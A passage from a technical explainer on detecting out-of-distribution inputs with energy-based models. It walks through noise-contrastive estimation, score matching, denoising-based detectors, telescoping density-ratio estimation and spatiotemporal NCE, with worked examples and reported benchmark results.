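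log p(x) − log p(y) = E(y) − E(x)

The normalizing constant Z cancels, training needs no formula for the noise distribution, and the noise is always close to the data. However, training compares only neighbouring inputs, so it does little to constrain energies far from the data, where many OOD inputs lie.

This method did badly in an early test on images. In the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) trained energy-based models this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs, adding random Gaussian noise to the pixels. The thesis reports the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five noise levels.

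| Noise level (standard deviation) | House numbers | LSUN scenes | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set from the data's variance | 16.5 | 68.2 | 100.0 |
| 1.0 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 82.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.0001 | 23.0 | 64.2 | 100.0 |
| 0.000001 | 31.5 | 54.8 | 93.8 |

Random guessing would score the share of test images that count as positive on this measure. That share would be about 28% for the standard test sets of photographs and house numbers, with the photographs as positives, so four of the five models probably ranked the two sets in the wrong order. Elflein dropped the method after these results.

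The near-perfect detection of pure noise suggests that a model trained to tell clean photographs from grainy copies learns to treat grain as a sign of an unusual input. That could explain the results on house numbers, which are smoother than most photographs and so would look very clean. The thesis doesn't test this explanation, and one set of runs with small networks can't rule out that better tuning would have helped. But the equivalent for text, training a model to tell a client's letter from a copy with a few words changed, has the same weakness as token replacement.

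Song and Kingma analyse a closely related method in which the noise is the data perturbed by a small fixed shift. As the shift shrinks to zero, the classifier's task becomes matching the slope of the log density at each data point, and the noise distribution drops out of the loss.

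## Learning an energy from its gradient

A network can also learn the slope of the log density directly, without a classifier. For an input with many coordinates, such as the pixel values of an image, the slope is a list of numbers, one per coordinate, written ∇ log p(x). It points in the direction the log density rises fastest, and its size is the steepness of that rise. Researchers call it the score, or gradient score, but it is unrelated to the OOD score.

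The gradient score is convenient because the partition function Z drops out of it. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every input,

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) − ∇ log Z = −∇E(x)

With E(x) = x²/2 in one dimension, the gradient of the log density is −x, which we can compute without knowing that Z is about 2.5. Song and Kingma explain why a model that matches the gradient of the data's log density everywhere has learned the whole distribution. If two log densities have the same gradient everywhere, they can differ only by a constant, and the constant must be zero because both densities integrate to one. In practice, the data cover only part of the space, which causes most of the method's problems.

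### Hyvärinen's objective

Score matching fits an energy by minimising the average of ½‖∇ log p_data(x) − ∇ log p_model(x)‖² over the data, a quantity known as the Fisher divergence. Nobody knows the first of the two gradients. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen showed that integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant, what remains is the average over the data of

Σᵢ [ ½ (∂E/∂xᵢ)² − ∂²E/∂xᵢ² ]

The first term is small when the energy is flat at the data points, and the second lowers the total when the energy curves upward around them. Minimising the total puts the data points at local minima of the energy.

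Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is E(x) = a·x²/2. The objective is then 2a² − a, which is lowest at a = 1/4, and that is the energy of a Gaussian with variance 4. (Song and Kingma print a plus sign before the second derivative, which is right for a log density but not for an energy. It would give a = −1/4, and exp(−E) would then grow without limit.)

According to Song and Kingma, the computation needed for all the second derivatives grows with the square of the number of coordinates. A variant called sliced score matching compares slopes only along random directions, so its computation grows linearly.

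### Learning to remove noise

In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a version that needs no second derivatives. It adds Gaussian noise to each data point, x̃ = x + σz, and trains a network s(x̃) to minimise

‖s(x̃) + z/σ‖²

In other words, the network predicts the added noise, with the sign reversed and divided by σ. This works because many clean points could have produced the same noisy point. With a squared error, the best output is the average of the targets, which is (average clean point − x̃)/σ². Tweedie's formula, which Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive in a slightly more general form, relates that average to the density q of the noisy data:

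E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² · ∇ log q(x̃)

So the best output is the gradient score of q. If the clean data are standard Gaussian and σ = 1, the noisy data have variance 2 and their gradient score is −x̃/2. For a noisy value of 3, the best guess at the clean value is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

The network learns the density of the noisy data rather than the clean data. Reducing the noise brings the two densities closer, but it also makes the target z/σ very large, around 100 per coordinate at σ = 0.01, and training becomes erratic. The usual solution is to train one network on many noise levels, with the level as an extra input. Diffusion models, the standard image generators, are trained this way.

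The noise level also determines where the network learns anything. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) illustrates this with two clusters of points. With little noise, the training points stay close to the clusters, so the network's output is uninformative farther out, where anomalies fall. With a lot of noise, familiar and anomalous inputs get gradients of similar size.

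Their remedy for tabular data is to give each column its own noise level, σ = 0.5 · (1 + 0.33 · (κ − 3)), kept between 0.1 and 2. The kurtosis κ measures how heavy the column's tails are. A Gaussian column (κ = 3) gets σ = 0.5, and a column with κ = 6 gets about 1. Across 57 tabular datasets, this raised the average area under the precision-recall curve from 0.584 to 0.627.

Those training sets contained only normal rows. When the researchers left anomalies in the training data, the method averaged 0.188. Skipping the training points that seemed to lie in sparse regions raised the average to 0.343. An operator who trains on unreviewed logs of past traffic is also training on data with anomalies left in.

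### Three OOD scores from the same training

One option is to use the energy itself as the detection score. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) does this for videos of people moving, represented as sequences of joint positions. Its network outputs a single number and is trained so that the gradient of that number matches the denoising target. The energy has a different unknown constant at each noise level, so *STEP* standardises it at each level using its mean and variance on the training data, then takes the largest value across levels. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.901 on UBnormal, a benchmark of synthetic videos.

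They first had to change the noise, because independent noise on every joint produced bodies with warped bones, and the network used its capacity on poses that no person could take. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of movement, and adding noise to those instead gave plausible variations. Noise that covers a space evenly can therefore waste a network's capacity if most of that space contains impossible inputs.

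A second option is the size of the gradient, which Livernoche and colleagues use. It should be large where the density falls away from the data. But it shares a problem with plain likelihood. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian described earlier, the gradient of the log density is −x, so its size is about 32 at a typical sample and zero at the origin. A detector that flags only large gradients would rank the origin as the most familiar input. The gradient is also zero midway between two equal clusters.

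*Geometry over Density* (Li et al.) avoids this by comparing an image with about 100 familiar ones, so a value that is too low can mark the image as OOD, as can one that is too high. Its main feature is the squared size of the predicted noise, summed over noise levels. The paper calls this an energy, though it isn't one in the sense of E(x). A second feature tracks changes between levels. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the reference and house numbers as OOD, the AUROC was 0.951.

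The third option is the denoising error. The detector adds noise to an input, uses the network to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The network was trained to minimise this error, so it should be low for inputs like its training data and higher for others.

### Two distant groups

Suppose the data form two Gaussian groups with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. In one version each group has half the data, and in the other the left group has 90%.

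| x | Gradient score, 50/50 | Gradient score, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (centre of the left group) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −3 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| 5 (centre of the right group) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradients of the two versions differ noticeably only within about one unit of the midpoint, where only one sample in 30,000 falls. Wherever there are data, the gradients agree to many decimal places. A model trained on these gradients can't learn that, in the second version, the energy should be 2.2 nats higher at the centre of the right group than at the centre of the left group.

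For the law firm, the groups might be messages in English and in Swahili. Score matching could learn the shape of each group well and still set the energy of the Swahili group relative to the English one to any value, so a single threshold might flag every Swahili message or none. Contamination is also a concern, because if a handful of spam messages slipped into a reference set of a million, their true energy would be more than ten nats higher, but the gradients around them would be the same as if spam were common.

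Wenliang and Kanagawa demonstrated this limitation on one-dimensional Gaussian mixtures in 2020, according to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026). *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that also matching second derivatives doesn't solve the problem, and that matching the change in density over noise levels can fail too.

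*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes a simple workaround, which is to sort the data into clusters, fit a separate model to each, and weight each model by the number of samples in its cluster. A law firm could treat each language as a cluster and set the weights by counting its messages in each language. The method is harder to apply when nobody knows what the groups are.

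Larger noise levels also help, because they make the groups overlap. With σ = 5 in the example, the best guess at the clean value behind a noisy −5 is −3.77 if the groups are equal and −4.85 if the left one has 90% of the data, so the denoiser has to learn the proportions. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) compare weights of 0.5 and 0.8 and find the same pattern. They prove for Gaussian mixtures that, under mild conditions, a low denoising loss averaged over all noise levels implies accurate weights. They also show that a badly chosen noise schedule can lose much of this benefit.

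Their result concerns the samples that a diffusion model generates, and generation starts at the highest noise level, where the gradient carries information about the proportions. A detector that reads only the gradient at low noise lacks that information. At high noise, though, the details that separate one kind of message from another are blurred.

### When OOD inputs are easier to denoise

The denoising error has a different weakness, which Javid and colleagues analyse. Even a perfect denoiser of the familiar data can make smaller errors on OOD inputs. They split the difference in average error into two parts:

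OOD error − ID error = B + M

M is the mismatch, the average squared distance between the output of the ID denoiser and that of an ideal denoiser for the OOD inputs, so it can't be negative. B is the error OOD inputs would have under their own ideal denoiser minus the error ID inputs would have under theirs. If the OOD inputs are simpler, B is negative and can outweigh M.

In a one-dimensional example, familiar inputs have variance 4, OOD inputs have variance 0.25, both have mean 0, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for familiar inputs multiplies the noisy value by 0.8, and the one for OOD inputs multiplies it by 0.2.

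| | Familiar inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the ID denoiser | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Error with the OOD denoiser | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| First minus second | −1.80 | 0.45 |

Here B is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 and M is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, so the error is 0.15 lower on the OOD inputs. The likelihood models failed on the same arrangement, where images of house numbers sat inside the wider spread of images of animals and vehicles.

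Javid and colleagues measured both parts on trained image models, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage house numbers had from being easy to denoise. More training would not have fixed this, because the decomposition already assumes a perfect denoiser.

The last row of the example suggests subtracting the error of a second denoiser trained on the OOD inputs. This cancels the part of the error that comes from the input's simplicity, and the average difference is then at least zero for OOD inputs and at most zero for familiar ones. But this method again requires an outlier proxy.

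DUO's OOD score combines the denoising error with a second signal, the denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Suppose the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD inputs lie halfway between them. With heavy noise, a denoiser can't determine which sheet a point came from, so it moves the point to the middle. That is the correct position for the OOD inputs, so their denoising error is low. But the denoiser's uncertainty about the two sheets is still measurable, because a small push towards one sheet changes its output a lot. DUO therefore nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the features in a middle layer respond.

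| Familiar images | OOD images | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.838 | 0.897 |

EigenScore, the best earlier method on average, also measures a denoiser's uncertainty but takes over 30 times as long per image. Even with the second signal, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against faces is 0.544, barely better than chance.

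DUO needs no OOD data, but it uses a proxy for that data to choose the layer. The researchers rotated and flipped in-distribution images and picked the layer whose sensitivity best separated the altered images from the originals. Text has no obvious equivalent. Reversing the word order, for example, would mostly select a layer that detects bad grammar.

Reported results for older detectors vary so much between papers that rankings may be unreliable. For DDPM-OOD, a 2023 detector based on reconstruction error, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as OOD, while Li and colleagues report 0.085 on the same pair. A reversed sign or a different set-up could explain the gap.

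### Training the energy without its gradient

A network can also output an energy without learning it through the gradient. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to give each image a single energy. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. A small penalty on the squared energies keeps them from drifting.

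Computing the OOD score then takes one pass through the network. With ImageNet photographs as the reference, the average AUROC over four OOD collections was 0.717, compared with 0.598 for the best of three diffusion models. The AUROC was 0.904 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and between 0.636 and 0.687 on the other three. On one of those, a collection of scenes called Places365, one diffusion model did better, with 0.669.

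The direct energy did better in the comparison, but the result isn't conclusive because the diffusion models needed a separate scoring procedure, and a better one might have improved their results. DUO's figures come from other image sets, so we can't use them to tell which approach is stronger.

In principle, this kind of training also accounts for group sizes, because it raises a group's energy when the model generates too many images of that group. In practice, the generator takes a limited number of steps, and Lee and colleagues say that better movement between distinct groups would help preserve diversity. Each training step also takes more computation than a denoising step because it requires generating images.

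### Replacing the gradient for text

None of this applies directly to text. Between "deposit" and "bicycle" there is no intermediate word, so the probability of a sentence has no slope. What a sentence does have is neighbours, for example all the sentences that differ from it in one token. The natural replacement for the gradient is the set of ratios

p(y) / p(x) = exp(E(x) − E(y))

for every neighbour y of x. Z cancels here too. In 2022 Meng and colleagues called these ratios, minus one, the concrete score. A text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 2.5 million neighbours, but a network can output all the ratios at once, with 50,000 numbers for each position.

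Squared error is a poor way to train them, because ratios must be positive and can differ by many orders of magnitude. In 2024 Lou and colleagues proposed a loss called score entropy. For a true ratio r and a prediction s, it is, up to a constant,

s − r · log s

The derivative with respect to s is 1 − r/s, so the loss is lowest at s = r and becomes infinite as s approaches zero. The ratio r is unknown for real text. As with Gaussian noise, the solution is to corrupt the text in a known way and use the probability of each corruption in place of r during training.

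Masked diffusion language models use the simplest corruption, which is to blank out each token with probability t. The network sees the remaining tokens and predicts the missing ones. The ratios follow from its predictions:

p(text with "deposit") / p(text with a blank there) = ((1 − t)/t) · P("deposit" | visible tokens)

Both probabilities here are probabilities of the corrupted texts. A model that fills in blanks well has therefore learned the discrete counterpart of the gradient score. The counterpart of the denoising error is the average loss on the blanked-out tokens.

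A detector based on these models could use either quantity, but its results would depend heavily on how many tokens are blanked. With only one token missing, the model can check only whether each word fits its neighbours. Like a classifier trained on replaced tokens, the detector would catch a misplaced word but probably miss a fluent question about a rash. With most tokens missing, a model trained on the firm's messages would assign high probabilities to legal words and low probabilities to the medical ones.

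The insensitivity to group sizes also carries over from continuous to discrete data. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) demonstrates this with a mixture of two Poisson distributions, which describe counts such as the number of calls in an hour. When the two are far apart, a version of the Fisher divergence for discrete data hardly changes with their proportions. English and Swahili messages are similarly far apart, since turning one into the other a word at a time produces many sentences that nobody writes. Heavy blanking connects the two groups, because when every token is missing, the model has to predict how often a message begins with a Swahili word, which depends on the share of Swahili messages.

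Simple OOD texts can also have the lower loss, just as simple images do. If the model of the familiar texts is perfect, then for any given rate of blanking

OOD loss − ID loss = (H_out − H_in) + KL

where H_in and H_out are the losses that an ideal model of each kind of text would have on its own texts, and KL measures how far the ID model's predictions are from the ideal ones for the OOD texts. Suppose legal messages have an ideal loss of 2.4 nats per missing token. An advertisement that repeats one slogan might have an ideal loss of 0.3, and the mismatch might add 1.2. The total of 1.5 would make the advertisement look more familiar than a client's letter. Comparing a tuned model with its base model would cancel much of the effect, as it does for autoregressive models.

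### Modelling activations

The alternative is to model something continuous that depends on the text. At each token, a language model passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which they call a Generative Latent Prior, on a billion of these activations. They collected them from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters while the models read web text.

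Training mixes an activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε in the proportions (1 − t) and t, and the network learns to predict ε − z₀ from the mixture. For the smaller Llama, each activation has 2,048 numbers. Each 60-fold increase in computing power halved the gap between the loss and its estimated floor. Samples from the trained model looked almost the same as real activations in a plot of their two main directions of variation, but the two still differed on a stricter measure of statistical distance.

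Luo and colleagues use the model mainly to repair activations that someone has altered to steer a language model's behaviour, and to find neurons that represent a single concept. They suggest as future work that a high loss might flag unusual or out-of-distribution activations. This loss is the denoising error, so the decomposition in DUO applies. Activations that vary little could therefore have a low loss even if the firm's clients never produce them.

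The choice of reference is a bigger obstacle for the law firm. The model learned from activations on web text, a reference as broad as a pretraining corpus. The firm could train a model on its own messages instead, but 10,000 messages of 100 tokens each yield only a million activations, a thousandth of what Luo and colleagues used. The firm might do better to fine-tune a copy of the general model on those activations and compare the two models' losses. This would also reduce the problem of simple inputs.

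A tuned assistant also produces somewhat different activations from the base model. To test the effect, Luo and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with versions that their own model had partly noised and then denoised. The damage to predictions was 0.051 for the larger base Llama, whose activations they had trained on, and 0.086 for its instruction-tuned version. The prior therefore transfers fairly well, but an operator should still set any threshold using activations from the deployed model.

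### How averaging hides a strange text

The Generative Latent Prior treats every token separately, but a detector has to score a whole message. The easiest way is to average the token losses, but averaging has the weakness already noted for per-token energies. If ordinary tokens have a loss of 1 and a 300-token message contains a strange passage of 20 tokens with a loss of 4, the average rises only to 1.2. Taking the largest loss instead would catch the passage, but long messages would raise more false alarms because they have more chances to contain one odd token.

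Averaging the activations themselves can be worse, since opposite values cancel. *AP-OOD* gives an example with texts of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every OOD token differs from the familiar ones, but both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

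The proposed method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β · w·z), so tokens that point along w get more weight. With w = (1, 1) and β = 2, the token at (1, 1) gets almost all the weight in a familiar text, and the weighted average is about 2 along w. In an OOD text, both tokens are 0 along w, and so is their average. The detector adds up the squared differences from the familiar data over many learned directions. When β = 0, the weights are equal, and with enough directions the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the data.

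The main test used PEGASUS, an older summarisation model trained on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance on plain averages with the weighted method. The last two columns give the share of OOD texts that each detector accepted when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| OOD texts | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, weighted | Accepted, plain average | Accepted, weighted |
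|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Newsroom articles | 0.864 | 0.985 | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Samsum chats | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The plain average was good enough for Reddit posts and chats, which look nothing like news. The weighting was needed for articles from other publishers, which mostly resemble the familiar texts. On average across the four collections, the method accepted 4.7% of OOD texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Training used only familiar texts.

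The gain was much smaller for translation from English to French, where the weighted method lowered the average share of accepted OOD texts from 77.1% to 70.4%.

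## Crossing a large gap with annealed interpolants

The log ratios of about 420 nats for random tokens and 40 for base-model noise are probably both too large for a single classifier to estimate. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found that classification usually works when the KL divergence (the average log ratio over the data) is below about 20 nats. A larger gap is called a density chasm, and estimates across it are often severely inaccurate.

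They traced the problem to sample size with a one-dimensional example. The data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise follows one with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier has a single parameter with one exactly correct value, and a grid search finds the value that minimizes the loss. Even so, with 10,000 samples the minimum lies far from the correct value. The noise sample closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away, more than 100 standard deviations of the data, so any classifier that switches from "data" to "noise" within that gap separates the samples perfectly. Each time the number of samples is multiplied by the same factor, the error falls by only a fixed amount, so reducing the error linearly takes exponentially more data. Two other common loss functions gave the same result. The divergence in this example is only about 13 nats, so 20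 nats is a rule of thumb and not a safe limit.

### Ten small steps

Suppose the noise is a Gaussian centred at 0 and the data a Gaussian centred at 10, both with variance 1. The KL divergence is 10²/2 = 50 nats. Now put nine more Gaussians in between, centred at 1, 2, and so on up to 9. Neighbours are one unit apart, so their divergence is only 0.5 nats, and a classifier can estimate each ratio well. The log ratio of the Gaussian at k + 1 to the one at k is

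x − k − 0.5

Adding these up for k = 0 to 9 gives 10x − 50, which is the log ratio of data to noise. At x = 10, the ten terms are 9.5, 8.5, and so on down to 0.5, and they add up to 50.

We can work out how much this saves for an easier version of the problem, in which the classifier already knows the shape of each log ratio and has to learn only its constant. With N samples divided equally between two distributions p and q, the variance of the estimated constant is about

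(4/N) · (1/H − 1), where H = ∫ 2p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) dx

H measures overlap, from 0 for distributions that never produce the same inputs to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the total number of samples needed to estimate the constant with a standard error of 0.1 nats, using fresh samples for every step.

| Equal steps from 0 to 10 | Total samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000,000 |
| 2 | 83,000 |
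| 5 | 12,200 |
| 10 | 10,300 |
| Very many | 10,000 |

For a gap of R units, the number of samples needed grows roughly as exp(R²/8) with one step and as R² with many. Most of the saving comes from the first few steps. If the gap is only one unit, splitting it saves less than 3% of the samples.

Breaking up a hard comparison in this way is called annealing. In 2023, Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski analysed its use for estimating normalising constants. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) cites that analysis as theoretical support for the view that several noise levels make NCE more sample-efficient. Real classifiers have to learn the shape of each ratio as well as its constant, an important difficulty that the calculation above leaves out.

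### Telescoping estimation

Real data don't come with a series of intermediate distributions, so Rhodes and colleagues build one by mixing samples. This doesn't require a formula for the intermediate distributions.

1. Draw a data sample and a noise sample and pair them at random.
2. For each pair, make a series of mixtures that changes gradually from data to noise.
3. Train a classifier for each pair of neighbouring mixtures. In practice, one network does most of the work for all of them and has a separate output for each step.
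4. For a new input, add up the logits of all the classifiers to get the log ratio of data to noise.

The OOD score is the negative of this sum. For continuous data, the mixture at step k is

x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x_data + α_k · x_noise

where α_k rises from 0 to 1. The square root keeps the variance constant when data and noise have the same variance, so that the classifiers can't separate neighbours by their spread alone.

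The spacing of the α_k matters. In the Gaussian example, ten equal steps in α put the first mixture at 9.95, very close to the data, and the last one before pure noise at 4.36, which leaves a final gap of 9.5 nats. Rhodes and colleagues tune the spacing and the number of steps. They treat a classifier loss close to zero during training as a sign that the two neighbouring distributions it compares are too far apart.

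For discrete data such as text, Rhodes and colleagues instead replace part of the data sample with the corresponding part of the noise sample. For the law firm, the first mixture could have one random token followed by 49 tokens of a client's question, the next two random tokens, and so on. The divergences of the fifty steps add up to the original 420 nats, an average of 8.4 nats per step. Rhodes and colleagues did not test this on language. Their closest experiment used grids of up to nine handwritten characters, treating each character as a discrete choice, and telescoping correctly estimated an average log ratio of about 35 nats.

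For continuous data, they trained energy-based models on images of handwritten digits with three kinds of noise. The figures are estimated bits per dimension (lower is better), and the ranges cover three ways of estimating the normalising constant.

| Noise fitted to the digits | Noise alone | Single classifier | Telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.96–2.01 | 1.35–1.39 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.33–1.48 | 1.22–1.24 |
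| Normalizing flow | 1.12 | 1.09–1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, the single classifier learned almost nothing, while telescoping gained about 360 nats per image. With the flow, which already generates passable digits, telescoping had no clear advantage. An operator with a good generative model of familiar inputs may therefore not need the extra steps.

*Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) closes the gap by improving the noise during training. Singh and colleagues train a normalizing flow alongside the energy to supply the noise, and extend the energy to a range of noise levels. Their models choose actions for robots, and matched or beat diffusion models on path-planning and block-pushing tasks.

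### Infinitely many steps

As the steps get smaller, the logit of each classifier shrinks towards zero, but the logit divided by the size of the step approaches a fixed value. This value is the time derivative of the log density, ∂/∂t log p(x | t), where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. The sum over steps becomes an integral:

log p(x | 1) − log p(x | 0) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p(x | t) dt

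In the Gaussian example, with the centre at 10t, the derivative is 10(x − 10t). At x = 10 it falls steadily from 100 to 0, and its integral is again 50.

Choi and colleagues derived a training objective for this limit. Gutmann and colleagues note that it improved performance and removed the need to choose the number of steps. The true derivative for real data is unknown, but a network can learn it by training on the derivative for each known clean input, as in denoising score matching. The derivative for each clean input has a simple formula.

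Integrating makes such a detector slow, because the network has to be evaluated at many noise levels for each message. Alternatively, the network can output an energy E(x, t) and be trained through its time derivative. Training then takes more compute, because the optimiser has to differentiate through a derivative, but afterwards a single evaluation at t = 1 gives the energy of a clean input.

### Classifiers used where they were not trained

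At x = 10 in the Gaussian example, the classifier for the step from 0 to 1 has to output a logit of 9.5. Its training samples nearly all lie between −3 and 4, so it was not trained on inputs near 10. The correct logit here is linear in x, so a linear classifier would extrapolate correctly, but a neural network might not.

Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, show that this happens even in one dimension. They placed three mixtures between two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, and trained the four classifiers. Each classifier was accurate on samples from the distributions it had trained on, but the individual estimates and their sum deteriorated on samples from the two original Gaussians.

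Rhodes and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They found no sign of the problem in their experiments and guessed that sharing most of the network among the classifiers helps, because samples from all the mixtures then influence every classifier. They also said the question deserved more work.

Srivastava and colleagues propose training a single classifier to predict which distribution each input came from, choosing among the two original distributions and at least one auxiliary distribution that overlaps with them. The same argument as for two classes shows that, at the optimum, the difference between the outputs for classes i and j is log p_i(x) − log p_j(x) wherever any of the distributions has positive density. Every output now trains on samples from every distribution. Their estimates were often markedly better than those of telescoping, on both synthetic and real data. With finite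 samples, though, no classifier can measure how rare a distribution's samples are where none fell, so part of the estimate still depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Changing the noise level or the input

Yu and colleagues argue that using many noise levels does not by itself prevent such failures. They divide training methods into temporal methods, which compare the same input at two noise levels, and spatial methods, which compare two inputs at the same noise level. Telescoping and time-derivative matching are temporal, while score matching and conditional NCE are spatial.

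To see where each goes wrong, take standard Gaussian noise and data in two groups, centred at −5 and 5 with variance 1. Noisy inputs are mixtures

x_t = (1 − t) · x_noise + t · x_data

and we want to know how much more probable a familiar input at 5 is than one at −5.

A spatial method has to add up small differences along a path from −5 to 5. At t = 1 the path crosses a region around 0 where hardly any samples fall, so the total can be badly wrong. This is the insensitivity to group weights described in the previous section.

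A temporal method holds the input at 5 and follows its density from clean data to pure noise, where the density is known. It does the same at −5 and compares the results. The table shows how unusual the value 5 is as the noise increases.

| t | Centre of the right-hand group | Standard deviation | Distance of 5 from the centre, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.79 | 1.6 |
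| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

For much of the path, a value of 5 is so rare that the network has no samples from which to learn its density.

If the input can move as the noise level changes, it can follow the centre of its group from 5 through 2.5 to 0, staying where samples are plentiful. The matching path from −5 also stays where samples are plentiful, and the two paths meet at pure noise without crossing the gap between the groups.

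Yu and colleagues tested this reasoning on one-dimensional data with two narrow groups, varying the distance between the groups and their distance from the noise. The temporal method's errors grew as the data moved away from the noise, and the spatial method's errors grew as the groups moved apart. A method that used both kinds of comparison had almost no error in either case.

### One classification task for all of them

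The general method is called spatiotemporal noise-contrastive estimation. It applies conditional NCE to a pair consisting of an input and its noise level.

1. Draw a noise level t and a noisy input x.
2. Change them into x′ and t′ by a random rule, called the perturbation.
3. Train a classifier to say which of the two pairs is the original.

The best possible logit is

log p(x, t) − log p(x′, t′) + log k(x′, t′ | x, t) − log k(x, t | x′, t′)

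where k is the probability of making the change in the given direction. The operator chooses k, so the last two terms are known, and the first two come from the energy network and a second network that learns log Z at each noise level. Different perturbations turn this one task into many older methods.

| What the perturbation changes | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Noise level, from pure noise to clean data or back | Original NCE |
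| Noise level, by a small amount | A version of telescoping |
| Noise level, by an infinitesimal amount | Time-derivative matching |
| Clean input, by a small amount | Conditional NCE |
| Clean input, by an infinitesimal amount | Score matching |
| Both, by infinitesimal Gaussian amounts | Dual score matching |

Dual score matching (Guth et al., 2025) jointly trains the energy's derivatives with respect to the input and time. Comparing noise levels also removes the need to standardise the energy at each level, as *STEP* did, because the comparisons link each level to the next, and the known density of pure noise then fixes the energy at all of them.

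Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the true density with unlimited data if the perturbation stays fixed and can reach any combination of input and noise level from any other. As with ordinary NCE, this coverage doesn't guarantee good results from limited samples.

### Choosing the perturbation

The simplest rule changes either the input or the noise level, chosen at random. Another changes the noise level and adds Gaussian noise to the input. In high dimensions, both rules tend to move inputs away from the data. Suppose a group has the same standard deviation in each of 784 coordinates, and the perturbation adds noise with that standard deviation. The squared distance from the group's centre then doubles on average, but among real samples it varies by only about 5%. The perturbed input's squared distance is therefore about twenty standard deviations above the average for real samples,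 which makes the classifier's task easy again.

The rule that Yu and colleagues recommend follows the interpolant itself. If the new noise level is noisier (t′ < t), the perturbation shrinks the input and adds noise:

x′ = (t′/t) · x + Gaussian noise with variance (1 − t′)² − (t′/t)² · (1 − t)²

If the new level is cleaner, the perturbation is a denoising step. This step requires the gradient of the log density, so the method uses the energy network's current gradient and holds it fixed during each update.

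If the noising and denoising steps were exact inverses, the original and the changed pair would be statistically indistinguishable, and the correct logit would be zero everywhere. The network can still learn from this task, because its logit depends on its own energies. Write e(x, t) for the true log density minus the model's. For small errors, the loss is then about

2 log 2 + ¼ · average of (e(x′, t′) − e(x, t))²

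Any change in the model's error between the two points raises the loss, so the loss does not flatten as it does across a density chasm. But Yu and colleagues prove that when the steps are very small and the gradients are exact, the leading term of the loss reduces to ordinary score matching over all noise levels. The steps therefore probably need to be large enough for the other terms to matter.

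The theorem about unlimited data does not cover this recommended version, because the version's perturbation changes as the network learns. In the main experiment, the network's own gradients worked about as well as the true ones.

### Results on images and molecules

To measure errors directly, Yu and colleagues made data with a known density by placing a narrow Gaussian around each of 100 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image. The resulting groups are separate from each other and barely overlap with standard Gaussian noise. The third column of the table lists the typical error in nats, converted from the logarithm of the mean squared error. The last column lists the typical error after correcting the normalising constant. This corrected error matters more for a detector because a constant offset doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

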